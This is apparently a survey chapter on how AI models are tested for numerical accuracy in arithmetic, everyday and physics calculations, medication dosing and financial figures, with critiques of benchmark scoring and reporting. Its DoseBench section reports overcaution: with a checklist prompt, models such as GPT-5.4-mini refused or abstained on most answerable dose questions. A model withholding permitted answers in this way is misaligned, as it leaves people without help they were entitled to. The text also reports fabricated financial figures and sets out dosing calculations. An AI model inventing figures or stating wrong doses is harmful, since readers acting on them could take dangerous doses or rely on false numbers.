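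| Gemini 3 setting | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% | 293 |
| High reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% | 6,247 |

Longer reasoning closed most of the gap on longer numbers. It helped tasks that require a procedure, such as addition, about three times as much as tasks that require reading a number correctly, such as comparison. This makes sense because extra steps can't restore a digit the model misread at the start.

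The fall from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter numbers is harder to interpret. Ni attributes it to overthinking, with extra steps introducing new errors. But the survey doesn't give the number of questions, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Visible replies also averaged 169 tokens at the low setting, against 38 at the high setting, which suggests that even at the low setting the model often worked in steps but wrote them in the reply. Ni correctly states that 6,247 is 21.3 times 293, although a summary table later in the survey gives about 18 times.

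The benefit also depends on the kind of question. On school word problems with altered numbers, high reasoning raised Gemini 3's score from 26.4% to 78.2%. On a separate set of arithmetic questions, the score rose only from 77.0% to 77.2%. A buyer deciding whether to pay for longer reasoning has to test it on the questions the system will get.

### Everyday calculations in 2025

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 everyday questions in subjects such as finance, health, construction and physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. All five are several generations old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the questions are still useful examples of how scoring affects a result.

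One question asked for the balance after 18 months on a deposit of $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Eighteen months contain 78 weeks, so the answer is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^78 = $53,892.27

Gemini and Grok got this right. The other three came close.

| Model | Stated balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | $53,908.65 | $16.38 too high |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $53,906.50 | $14.23 too high |
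| DeepSeek V3.2 | $53,890.45 | $1.82 too low |

Small errors grow in this kind of calculation. For example, rounding the weekly rate to 0.096% before compounding it over 78 weeks lowers the balance by more than $6. A reviewer could reject the answers from ChatGPT-5 and Claude without knowing the correct one, because both were above $53,894.21, the most the account could hold even with continuous compounding.

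The largest of these errors is 0.03% of the balance, but the benchmark counted all three as failures because an answer had to match the displayed result exactly after rounding. It also failed Gemini for giving a body mass index of 31.8 when the exact value, 31.87, rounds to 31.9. Herambourg and colleagues classified 34.7% of all errors as precision or rounding errors and 33.4% as calculation errors. If every precision or rounding error had counted as correct, the average score would have risen from about 54% to about 70%.

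At least one answer in the paper's list of errors seems to have a different cause from the one given. In the problem, a 35-year-old with $40,000 saves $500 a month at 7% a year until age 67. The answer key gives $1,009,919.76, and Grok answered $1,056,211.38. The paper attributes the difference to a slip of about $48 in one step, which can't account for a gap of more than $46,000. Both totals are correct to the cent under different assumptions. The key treats the savings as $6,000 deposited at the end of each year, and Grok's figure fits $6,000 deposited at the start of each year, although the person in the problem saves monthly. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal this kind of assumed value.

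Other failures were real errors. ChatGPT-5 gave the odds of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76 as 1 in 401,397, when the correct answer is 1 in 520,521. That is an error of 23%, which is outside any reasonable tolerance.

Most of the team, including the corresponding authors, work for Omni Calculator, a company that publishes online calculators. Both the questions and the answer key came from its calculators, and the paper concludes that language models should pass calculations to dedicated software. The conclusion is sensible, and Bie and colleagues' result with code execution supports it. But the company benefits when chatbots score low, and strict scoring against its own calculators' assumptions lowers their scores. The 45 to 63% is best read as the rate of agreement with Omni's calculators.

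### Research calculations in 2026

A year later, in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers turned formulas into questions with numerical answers that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the correct final answer on 49 of the problems, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but experts then found errors in their own solutions. No other system solved the one problem it missed.

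This is the strongest evidence against the idea that language models can't be trusted with numbers. It doesn't contradict the addition tests, because the systems worked under very different conditions. GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs and had up to eight hours for most problems. One problem requires solving a set of differential equations numerically, which is impractical without a computer. Bie and colleagues asked older models for an immediate answer, and all but one couldn't run code.

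GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 without web search, so it didn't depend on looking things up. But it could still run code, so the test can't show how well it calculates without running code. Such systems can rely heavily on tools. On the longer research tasks in another benchmark, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting made a median of 111 tool calls and took about an hour per task.

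Bie and colleagues regard tools as a patch, since a general-purpose system that can't add reliably may have other undiscovered weaknesses. That is a fair concern for anyone trying to understand these models, but the patch is good enough for someone who needs a dependable number, provided the model actually used the tool and copied the result correctly. Knowing which model produced a calculated figure is therefore not enough to judge it, because the same model may run a script in one product and do the arithmetic internally in another.

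A score of 49 out of 50 is also only a rough estimate of a system's accuracy. Chandra and colleagues ran each system once, and with so few problems, the true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%. Cheaper systems with the same tools did much worse. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27 and GLM-5.3 solved 21.

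Since these systems could hand the arithmetic to a program, their errors mostly arose elsewhere. Gemini and GLM-5.3 took formulas for five dimensions from a published paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem. Similar errors in choosing a formula occur in engineering. GLM-5.3 also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and it spread to the later answers. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, but in one that it missed, it used starting values from a paper it had found online instead of the ones given in the question. Only comparing those values with the question would have exposed the mistake. With web search turned off, it used the right values.

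## Measuring errors in medication doses

Language models' results on published dosing tests range from perfect scores to accuracy below 50%, largely because the tests set different tasks. Dosing involves at least four tasks, and a model can do one well and another badly.

| Task | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating from a given rule | A child weighs 18 kg. How much is 15 mg per kilogram? | The arithmetic |
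| Recalling the rule | How much paracetamol per kilogram should a child get? | The rule |
| Adjusting for the patient | An older patient's kidneys filter 25 ml of blood a minute. Should the dose of this antibiotic change? | The rule for such patients, and a judgement on whether it applies |
| Deciding whether a dose is allowed | The child had 270 mg two hours ago. Can she have another 270 mg now? | The limits on dose, interval and daily total, and a check for missing facts |

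GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got every question right in a test of dose calculations for children. In ClashEval, the experiment with altered documents, it answered 58% of dose questions correctly from memory. To find out why a system fails, testers therefore have to test each task separately. A question that includes the dosing rule tests calculation, and one that leaves it out tests recall as well. Changing one fact about the patient, such as kidney function, tests adjustment. To test decisions, testers can move a proposed dose from just under a limit to just over it, then delete a fact needed for the decision.

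### Calculating from a given rule

In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine medication calculation questions to three models and to 101 nurses from paediatric and neonatal departments. GPT-4o and Claude 3 scored 100%, the nurses averaged 93%, and the small open model Llama 3 8B scored 66%.

Exercises of this kind normally state the ordered dose, the patient's weight and the strength of the drug, leaving little but short arithmetic. The result is good evidence that the two larger models could do that arithmetic in mid-2024. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would fail on a ward, because nine questions are very few. A model that gets 72% of such questions right would still score nine out of nine about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes tenfold errors less often than one time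 in 3,200, the rate implied by the Canadian incident reports, would take about 9,600 questions with no tenfold errors. A short program can generate that many calculation questions, with answers, by varying the weights and strengths.

The models were also much faster, taking between 16 and 75 seconds while the nurses averaged 27 minutes. But the nurses' times had a standard deviation of more than two hours, probably because a few nurses left the survey open while they did something else.

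MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that Khandekar, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can work out the result of one of 55 medical calculators from a patient's notes. The calculators include conversions between steroid doses. The model has to find the inputs in the notes, recall the formula and then calculate. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got about half the answers right. A wrong answer could come from any of these steps, so the overall score doesn't show which one failed. Later versions correct errors in the original answer key, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

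### Recalling the rule

Doctors who switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another need to know how the two drugs compare in strength. In an invented example, which is not dosing advice, a patient takes 60 mg of morphine a day, and 1 mg of oxycodone is equivalent to 1.5 mg of morphine in the hospital's table. The equivalent dose is 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 mg of oxycodone. A model that treats the drugs as equally strong will answer 60 mg, and one that multiplies by 1.5 instead of dividing will answer 90 mg.

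*Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion* (Marton, Corpman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 commercial models on calculating equivalent opioid doses. The study divided each answer by the expected dose and checked whether the ratio fell within a tight band of 0.85 to 1.15 and a broad band of 0.6 to 1.7. If the right dose is 40 mg, the tight band accepts 34 to 46 mg and the broad band accepts 24 to 68 mg. An answer of 60 mg would therefore pass the broad test despite being a 50% overdose.

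In one part of the study, the researchers chose pairs of opioids and drew starting doses at random, equivalent to between 5 and 120 mg of morphine a day. Few answers fell in the tight band when the models had no reference. Each model used much the same wrong ratio whenever it converted a given pair of drugs, but the ratios varied widely between models and between pairs. This suggests that the models recalled the ratios wrongly, since arithmetic slips would scatter the answers. Comparing the answer with a second model's might reveal the error, but agreement would not prove that the ratio was right.

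The other part used fictional patients and described each case in four ways without changing the clinical facts. Differences in wording accounted for 76% of the variance in the answers to the same case. This is compatible with the stable ratios, because a model can give consistent answers to one wording and different but equally consistent answers to another. A tester who only repeats the original wording will then overestimate the system's reliability. Rewording the question several times is a better test and is closer to hospital use, where doctors may word the same request differently.

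Giving the models reference tables and explanations of the units improved the results significantly. More than half of them then got a high proportion of their morphine-equivalent conversions within the tight band. This is strong evidence that missing or faulty knowledge caused many of the errors. However, as many as six of the 13 models may not have reached that proportion even with the right table. These results are for the models as a group, so a hospital would still have to test the one it plans to use.

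### Adjusting for a patient's kidneys

The kidneys remove many drugs from the body. When the kidneys work poorly, a drug given at its normal dose can build up to a harmful level, but cutting the dose of an antibiotic too far can leave an infection untreated. The right dose depends on the drug, the degree of kidney damage and sometimes the settings of a dialysis machine.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the research assistant Scite. The test used the records of 100 older patients at a German hospital, who took an average of 11 drugs each. In October 2024, the researchers gave each chatbot every patient's drug list and filtration rate (the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute) and asked whether any dose should change. Each chatbot answered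 in English and German, and again eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers.

ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76% in English, and Gemini the lowest, 43% in German. These are percentages of a possible 21 points, only eight of which were for correct dose recommendations and dosing accuracy. The other 13 were for completeness, references, and advice such as consulting a professional, and the rater could deduct points for faults such as unnecessary information. An answer with entirely wrong doses could in principle score 13 out of 21, or 62%. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose needs separate scores for the dose items.

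Scores for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite fell, and potential harm rose, as patients' kidney function worsened. The correlation was weak, at −0.22 for ChatGPT, and the study included 62 patients with slightly reduced kidney function but only eight with severely reduced function and none with kidney failure. The questions left out body weight, the reason for each drug and whether the patient was on dialysis. The researchers chose this short format to resemble a quick question from a busy doctor, but they acknowledge that a sound dose adjustment may need those facts. For some patients, the best reply may therefore have been to ask for the missing information.

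There is also some doubt about the model's version, because the paper names a GPT-4o release dated 20 November 2024, three weeks after the researchers collected the last answer. They explain that they could not always see the exact version during the test, a common problem with chatbots on public websites. Testers should save the version name with each answer, or record that the supplier did not disclose it.

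*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases. Between July and September 2025, six specialists asked six chatbots, mostly in their free versions, for antibiotic doses for three invented patients: an adult whose kidneys had stopped producing urine and two children on continuous dialysis. The team had agreed on its answers beforehand from the research literature. It gave full credit for the same dose, interval and infusion time, and partial credit if only the total daily dose matched. It also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

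| Chatbot | Agreement with the team's answers | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-5 and Gemini used 2.5 Flash. The models behind Copilot and OpenEvidence were not disclosed. OpenEvidence, a tool built on medical literature, did best on every measure in the table, though UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that it gave a dangerously high dose.

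Claude's agreement falls from 69% to 28% when the answer key changes. The evidence for these patients is thin and experts often recommend a range, so some of the disagreement is not clearly error. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose across three identical requests, as a percentage of the lowest. At ChatGPT's average of 469%, the highest dose is nearly six times the lowest. This variation is harder to excuse, because at most one of two doses that far apart can suit the same patient.

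In one reply, Claude worked out the dialysis clearance of a 10 kg toddler correctly, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion. It stated that this equalled 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The conversion should be

320 mg ÷ 10 kg ÷ 24 hours = 1.3 mg per kilogram per hour

and 1.7 at the upper end, so the stated rate was ten times too high. The daily dose was also wrong, since the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of this weight. A nurse who followed the daily total would give half the needed dose or less. One who set the pump to the hourly rate would give 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, between 2.6 and 5.1 times the recommended amount. Hambrick and colleagues point out that equations can make such an answer look convincing to someone reading quickly.

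Perplexity cited only real sources that suited the patient's age and condition, but its doses varied more between repeats than those of four other chatbots. ChatGPT never acknowledged uncertainty, even though it agreed with the team's answers only half the time. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its replies.

The German study describes its chatbots' answers as highly reproducible, which seems to conflict with these results. But it compared average scores for many patients, so a dose that became too high for one patient could offset an improvement for another. Much of the score also came from features other than the dose. Even so, Gemini's scores for correct doses changed by 17% between the two dates for English questions about patients on 10 to 14 drugs. A better test of reproducibility would compare each patient's doses directly.

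Differences between the tasks help explain why these results fell short of the perfect scores on nine calculations. A calculation question includes its rule and has one answer, while the dialysis cases required the model to find a suitable rule in a small literature, combine it with the machine's settings and convert between several units. Model age alone would not explain the difference, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 in the dialysis cases, and GPT-5 came out after GPT-4o.

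### Deciding whether a dose is allowed

People at home more often ask whether they can take another tablet. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) present DoseBench, a test of 230 such questions about ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). They took 145 from public Reddit discussions, adapted 77 from existing datasets and wrote eight themselves. All concern adults and over-the-counter products.

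The answer to each question is "yes" if the rules on the American product label permit the dose, "no" if the dose breaks a rule, and "ambiguous" if the question lacks a necessary fact or calls for clinical judgement. The set contains 74 "yes" questions, 114 "no" questions and 42 ambiguous ones. Two people labelled every question independently and agreed on 222 of them.

Before approving a dose, a system has to check at least three conditions:

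- The single dose is no larger than the limit.
- Enough time has passed since the last dose.
- The new dose keeps the total for the past 24 hours within the daily limit.

All three conditions must hold for a "yes", but one known violation is enough for a "no". A request to take 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once is therefore prohibited even if the person says nothing about earlier doses.

A Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The answer is no, because each dose is twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, approved it because it checked only the daily total. It correctly calculated that total as 4,000 mg, which equals the general daily maximum, and a 12-hour interval between doses would also be acceptable. Some products have a lower daily limit, however. The label on 500 mg Extra Strength Tylenol allows only 3,000 mg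 in 24 hours.

Kousar and colleagues gave eight models each question five times and took the most common answer, counting ties as wrong. The false approval rate is the share of prohibited doses that a model classified as permitted. Consistency is the average share of the five answers that matched the most common one.

| Model | False approval rate | Accuracy | Consistency | Ambiguous questions recognised |
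|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9% | 54.8% | 93.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8% | 62.2% | 87.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 53.0% | 82.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% | 49.6% | 80.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 54.3% | 92.6% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 44.8% | 85.1% | 7.1% |

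GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra are half a point apart in accuracy, and they correctly refused almost the same number of the 114 prohibited doses, 56 and 55. But GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the prohibited doses, while GPT-5.6-terra approved 17. When GPT-5.6-terra failed to recognise a violation, it usually answered "ambiguous", whereas GPT-4o-mini usually said yes. An "ambiguous" answer is safer for the user than a wrong approval, although it leaves unanswered a question that the label could settle.

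A program that always answered "no" would score 49.6%, higher than Mistral-7B and level with Llama 3 8B. It would never approve a prohibited dose, but it would also reject every permitted one. A low false approval rate should therefore be reported with the share of permitted doses that the system approves. This share was only 51.4% for GPT-5.6-terra, compared with 87.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

Consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 points for every model. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, but its most common answer was wrong for almost half of the questions. Stated confidence was no more useful, because on average it was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A rule that accepts only answers with high stated confidence would therefore accept many wrong ones.

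Two changes to the instructions had different effects. One added a checklist covering the drug's strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, the 24-hour total and any missing information. The other added a fact sheet with the dosing rules and warnings. The two newest models responded as follows.

| Model and instructions | Accuracy | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
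| GPT-5.4-mini, standard | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| With checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| With drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| With both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, standard | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| With checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| With drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| With both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The checklist lowered false approvals and improved the recognition of ambiguous questions in all eight models, but half of them became less accurate. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses and recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions. However, it got only 31 of the other 188 questions right, so most people with an answerable question would have received no useful answer.

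The fact sheet raised accuracy in all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points, but six became worse at noticing missing information. Perhaps a model given a rule is more likely to apply it, even if the question doesn't say when the person took the last dose. The sheet did not lower the median false approval rate. Reference tables helped considerably in the opioid study because the models mostly needed the right ratio, but in DoseBench, a model with the right limits still has to work out what the person has taken and when.

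Using both additions lowered false approvals in seven models and raised accuracy in seven. The combination is a better starting point than either addition alone for a product that advises the public, but GPT-5.6-terra still approved about one in eight prohibited doses.

Kousar and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that searched each question for the drug, dose and time and then applied the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. The rules are simple enough for a program, but people describe their doses in too many ways for simple text searches. A form with separate boxes for product, amount and time would remove much of this difficulty but require more effort from a person in pain.

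Some answers in the test's answer key are debatable. In one question, a person wants to know whether they can take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg didn't work. The key marks this as ambiguous because the time of the first dose is missing. Yet the two amounts together equal one labelled dose of the Extra Strength product, so a pharmacist might reasonably say yes if the person had taken nothing else that day. The test also called for explanations of only one or two sentences, so the models had little room to write out a history of doses. Systems that reason at length or call a dosing program could do considerably better.

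These scores also don't show how the leading models of late 2026 perform. Five of the eight models tested are small or mid-sized open models from earlier years, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of 50 physics problems, was not tested. Its physics result gives some reason to expect better calculations, but those problems included the information needed to solve them, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a dosing question that leaves out the time of the last dose.

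### Doses and treatments that a model leaves out

All the tests so far begin with a question about a dose. A doctor may instead ask what to do for a patient, and the model may never mention that a dose needs reducing or that the patient needs a drug. A test that checks only the doses in the reply will miss these omissions.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, measures such omissions. The NOHARM benchmark starts from 100 cases based on written requests for advice that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Another 1,000 versions change details that should not affect the advice. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a named antibiotic at a stated dose, on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission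 if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Leaving out an action that all three doctors rated 9 counts as a severe error.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The rate of potentially severe errors ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across individual systems. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. Doing nothing would have been potentially severe in 37% of cases. Changing irrelevant details made every model perform worse, much as rewording did in the opioid study.

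These percentages are not rates of wrong doses, because the actions also include tests, referrals and counselling. The scoring program was also strict about omissions, and often counted an action as missing when the model's advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not have expected from the model. But if a doctor follows the plan as written, a missing instruction to stop a drug can do as much harm as an excessive dose.

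The same study included a randomised trial with 101 doctors. Those who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those limited to conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them. Human review can therefore remove correct advice along with errors, and a test of the model alone won't measure that loss.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that a later NOHARM comparison covered newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the clinical assistants of OpenEvidence and Doximity, a professional network for doctors. Doximity's assistant came first, but OpenEvidence disputes that score. The NOHARM study itself found no significant differences between clinical tools, so first place is a weak reason to choose one over another.

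### A comparison by a competing company

In October 2026, Doximity released a comparison of how AI tools handle medication doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company, which sells an alternative to general-use AI models, found that its new dose verification tool outperformed them and described them as rife with errors. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes the launch of a tool called DoseCheck as part of Doximity's efforts to compete on clinical reliability.

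The result is plausible, since Doximity says its assistant takes doses from validated tools instead of the model's memory, and both the opioid study and DoseBench found that reference information improved accuracy. But comparing a tool that has a dose database with a model that doesn't mainly measures the value of the database. A hospital would want to know how the general models perform with the same reference.

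A company can also favour its own product without falsifying anything, by asking about drugs its database covers well or using that database as the answer key. Omni Calculator's test of everyday calculations had a similar weakness. Before relying on Doximity's ranking, a buyer should ask for the questions and all the answers, then have an independent pharmacist mark a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer.

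### What to report besides accuracy

A useful report on a dose test gives the size and direction of the errors. Dividing each stated dose by the correct one shows both. A ratio of 0.1 is a tenfold underdose, 1 is correct and 10 is a tenfold overdose. The report should show how many answers fell within the tolerance, how many were moderately wrong and how many were wrong by a factor of ten or more. It should also list every answer that could have caused severe harm, however few there are, because a pharmacist can learn more from reading them than from a more precise average.

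If the system approves or refuses doses, the report should give its false approval rate, the share of permitted doses it refused, and its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers when it may abstain. Ambiguous questions need a separate count, because otherwise a system that asks for a missing weight can appear worse than one that guesses it correctly. In open-ended cases, someone also has to count the doses and adjustments the answer should have included.

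A report should list results for calculation, recall, adjustment and permission in separate rows, with the information the tester supplied for each. The opioid results would have been misleading if Marton and colleagues had combined the answers with and without reference tables. Testers should ask each question in several wordings, repeat each wording several times, and report the spread of doses for the same patient. The report should also give the model's name and version, the date of the test, the instructions, and any tools or documents the model could use. For the answer key, it should state which reference and edition the key follows, what tolerance it applies and how often two experts agreed on the answer.

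Finally, the report has to include the uncertainty in its rates. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the 114 prohibited doses, but a system that wrongly approves one such dose in 40 would also approve none of 114 about 6% of the time. If 10,000 people a month asked that system about a dose they shouldn't take, it would approve the dose for about 250 of them.

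## Measuring errors in financial figures

Financial tests are easier to mark than dosing tests because a company's accounts usually settle what its revenue was, while experts can disagree about a dose. A tester still has to check separately whether a system finds figures, combines them correctly, avoids inventing figures the accounts don't give, and notices when two figures conflict, because a system that does the first reliably may fail at the others. This income statement from a fictional company is enough to test all four abilities.

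| In thousands of dollars | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9,600 | 8,800 |
| Operating costs before restructuring | 8,450 | 7,570 |
| Operating profit before restructuring | 1,150 | 1,230 |

A note under the table adds that restructuring cost $0.5 million in 2025 and nothing in 2024.

- Finding a figure: what was revenue in 2025?
- Combining figures: what was the operating margin in 2025, after restructuring?
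- Noticing an absence: what was the margin in 2023? The statement doesn't cover that year, so any percentage is a fabrication.
- Checking for errors: the tester changes the 2025 costs to 8,540 and asks whether the statement adds up.

### How a wrong figure gives a believable margin

The operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. Three easy mistakes give these results for 2025.

| Mistake | Calculation | Margin |
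|---|---|---|
| None | (1,150 − 500) ÷ 9,600 | 6.8% |
| Profit taken from 2024 | (1,230 − 500) ÷ 9,600 | 7.6% |
| Revenue taken from 2024 | (1,150 − 500) ÷ 8,800 | 7.4% |
| Table read as millions | (1,150 − 0.5) ÷ 9,600 | 12.0% |

None of these margins would look odd in a report. In the last row, the factor of a thousand doesn't cancel because the note is in millions and the table is in thousands. The margin in 2024 was 14.0%, and the scale error makes a fall of more than half from that level look modest.

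If the tester marks only the final percentage, 7.6% and 7.4% look like the same small error. The system should therefore also state each figure it used, with its period and unit, and the tester should mark those separately.

### Finding and combining figures

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) produced such questions from real annual reports without writing them by hand. They hid a number that the company had printed and asked a model to recover it.

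1. They took the section in which managers discuss the year's results from reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024.
2. Software separated the tables from the text and picked out amounts with a unit or scale, such as "$20.2 million".
3. Three models judged whether the tables and nearby text contained enough information to recover each amount. The main test kept the 2,406 amounts, from 453 companies, on which all three said yes.
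4. Software hid one amount at a time. The tested model saw the incomplete sentence, the sentences before and after it, and all the section's tables, each with the sentence introducing it. A hint told it whether to give a percentage or an absolute amount.
5. The scoring program compared value and unit separately. It treated "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as equal, and rounded both answers to the precision of the less precise one.

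The rounding rule is loose enough that "$1 billion" would match a true value of $1.23 billion. Testers who need accuracy to three digits should use a stricter rule.

Before the main test, financial experts labelled amounts from nine companies by hand. They found 300 that a reader could recover and sorted them by the calculation required.

| Model | Looking up one cell (212) | Comparing one quantity across periods or categories (58) | Combining two quantities (22) | Combining three or more (8) |
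|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

Most models did worse as the calculations became more complex, but the last column covers only eight questions. The main test had ten more of that kind, and Gemini got nine right, Claude eight and GPT-4.1 three. Eighteen questions are too few to give a useful failure rate. Gemini also did slightly better in the main test at combining two quantities than at looking up one, so the decline is much clearer for the weaker models.

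Claude scored 95.6% overall in the main test, Gemini 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. These three models had also selected the questions, which may have favoured them. In the expert-labelled sample, experts rejected 11 of the 287 amounts that all three models had accepted. If the main test contains a similar share, about 4% of its questions have no recoverable answer, and Claude's score would be close to the maximum possible. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. A bank could apply the method to its own reports, which no model has seen in training.

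Wrong values were much more common than wrong units. In the expert-labelled sample, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right unit 95.3% of the time and the right value 57.0% of the time. Scale errors, such as answering "$150" instead of "$150 million", were a large part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting them would raise Llama's accuracy in the main test from 37.0% to 57.7%, so they caused about a third of its errors there.

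One hidden amount, a fund's $20.2 million investment in a venture, took several steps to work out. The fund had bought 90% of the venture, which paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. They overlooked the mortgage, which a table showed only indirectly, as a $7.2 million share of the debt belonging to an 18.1% stake. Gemini divided $7.2 million by 18.1% to get a mortgage of $39.7 million, subtracted it from the price, and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million to get the correct answer.

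Gemini's answer matched partly by luck. The division actually gives $39.8 million, and without intermediate rounding the result is $20.1 million, which the scoring program would have rejected. Because the table rounds the debt to $7.2 million, the investment could be anywhere from about $19.8 million to $20.3 million. A test's tolerance should be at least as wide as the uncertainty that rounded inputs create in the answer.

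### Noticing that a figure is absent

FAITH's main test discards amounts that a reader can't recover, but a tester can use them to check whether a system makes up a number. The experts found 824 such amounts among the 1,124 they examined, and at least two of the three models recognised 790 of those. But the instructions asked directly whether each amount was recoverable, whereas an analyst who asks for last year's margin assumes that it is.

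*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests whether models invent answers, using 204 questions about measures that a long document doesn't contain. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, invented none. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing an answer 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. AIMultiple, the industry analyst site that published the benchmark, doesn't say in its description that the documents are financial.

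Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on financial text can make it much worse at leaving figures out. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations. Each version summarised 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

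The study sorted unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. The table shows the share of summaries that a program flagged at each level. It also shows how many fabrications the program missed, out of those that two human annotators agreed on in a smaller sample.

| Level | Example | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations | Missed by the program |
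|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 1 of 88 |
| Covert-explicit: amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% | 34 of 73 |
| Covert-implicit: claim that implies a quantity | "maintained stable net debt" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 16 of 35 |

The original model's rates consist mostly of false alarms, because the program flagged amounts and phrases that the model had correctly taken from the text. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the most heavily trained version, but its results tables give 90.8%.

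In this study, a strict measure that searches only for currency amounts found the most fabrication and missed very few invented currency amounts. It doesn't cover the other two levels, and the programs for those missed nearly half of the confirmed cases. Invented amounts without a currency usually appeared in summaries that also contained an invented currency amount, so the strict measure still caught most of the bad summaries, but it would fail on a model that left out the currency.

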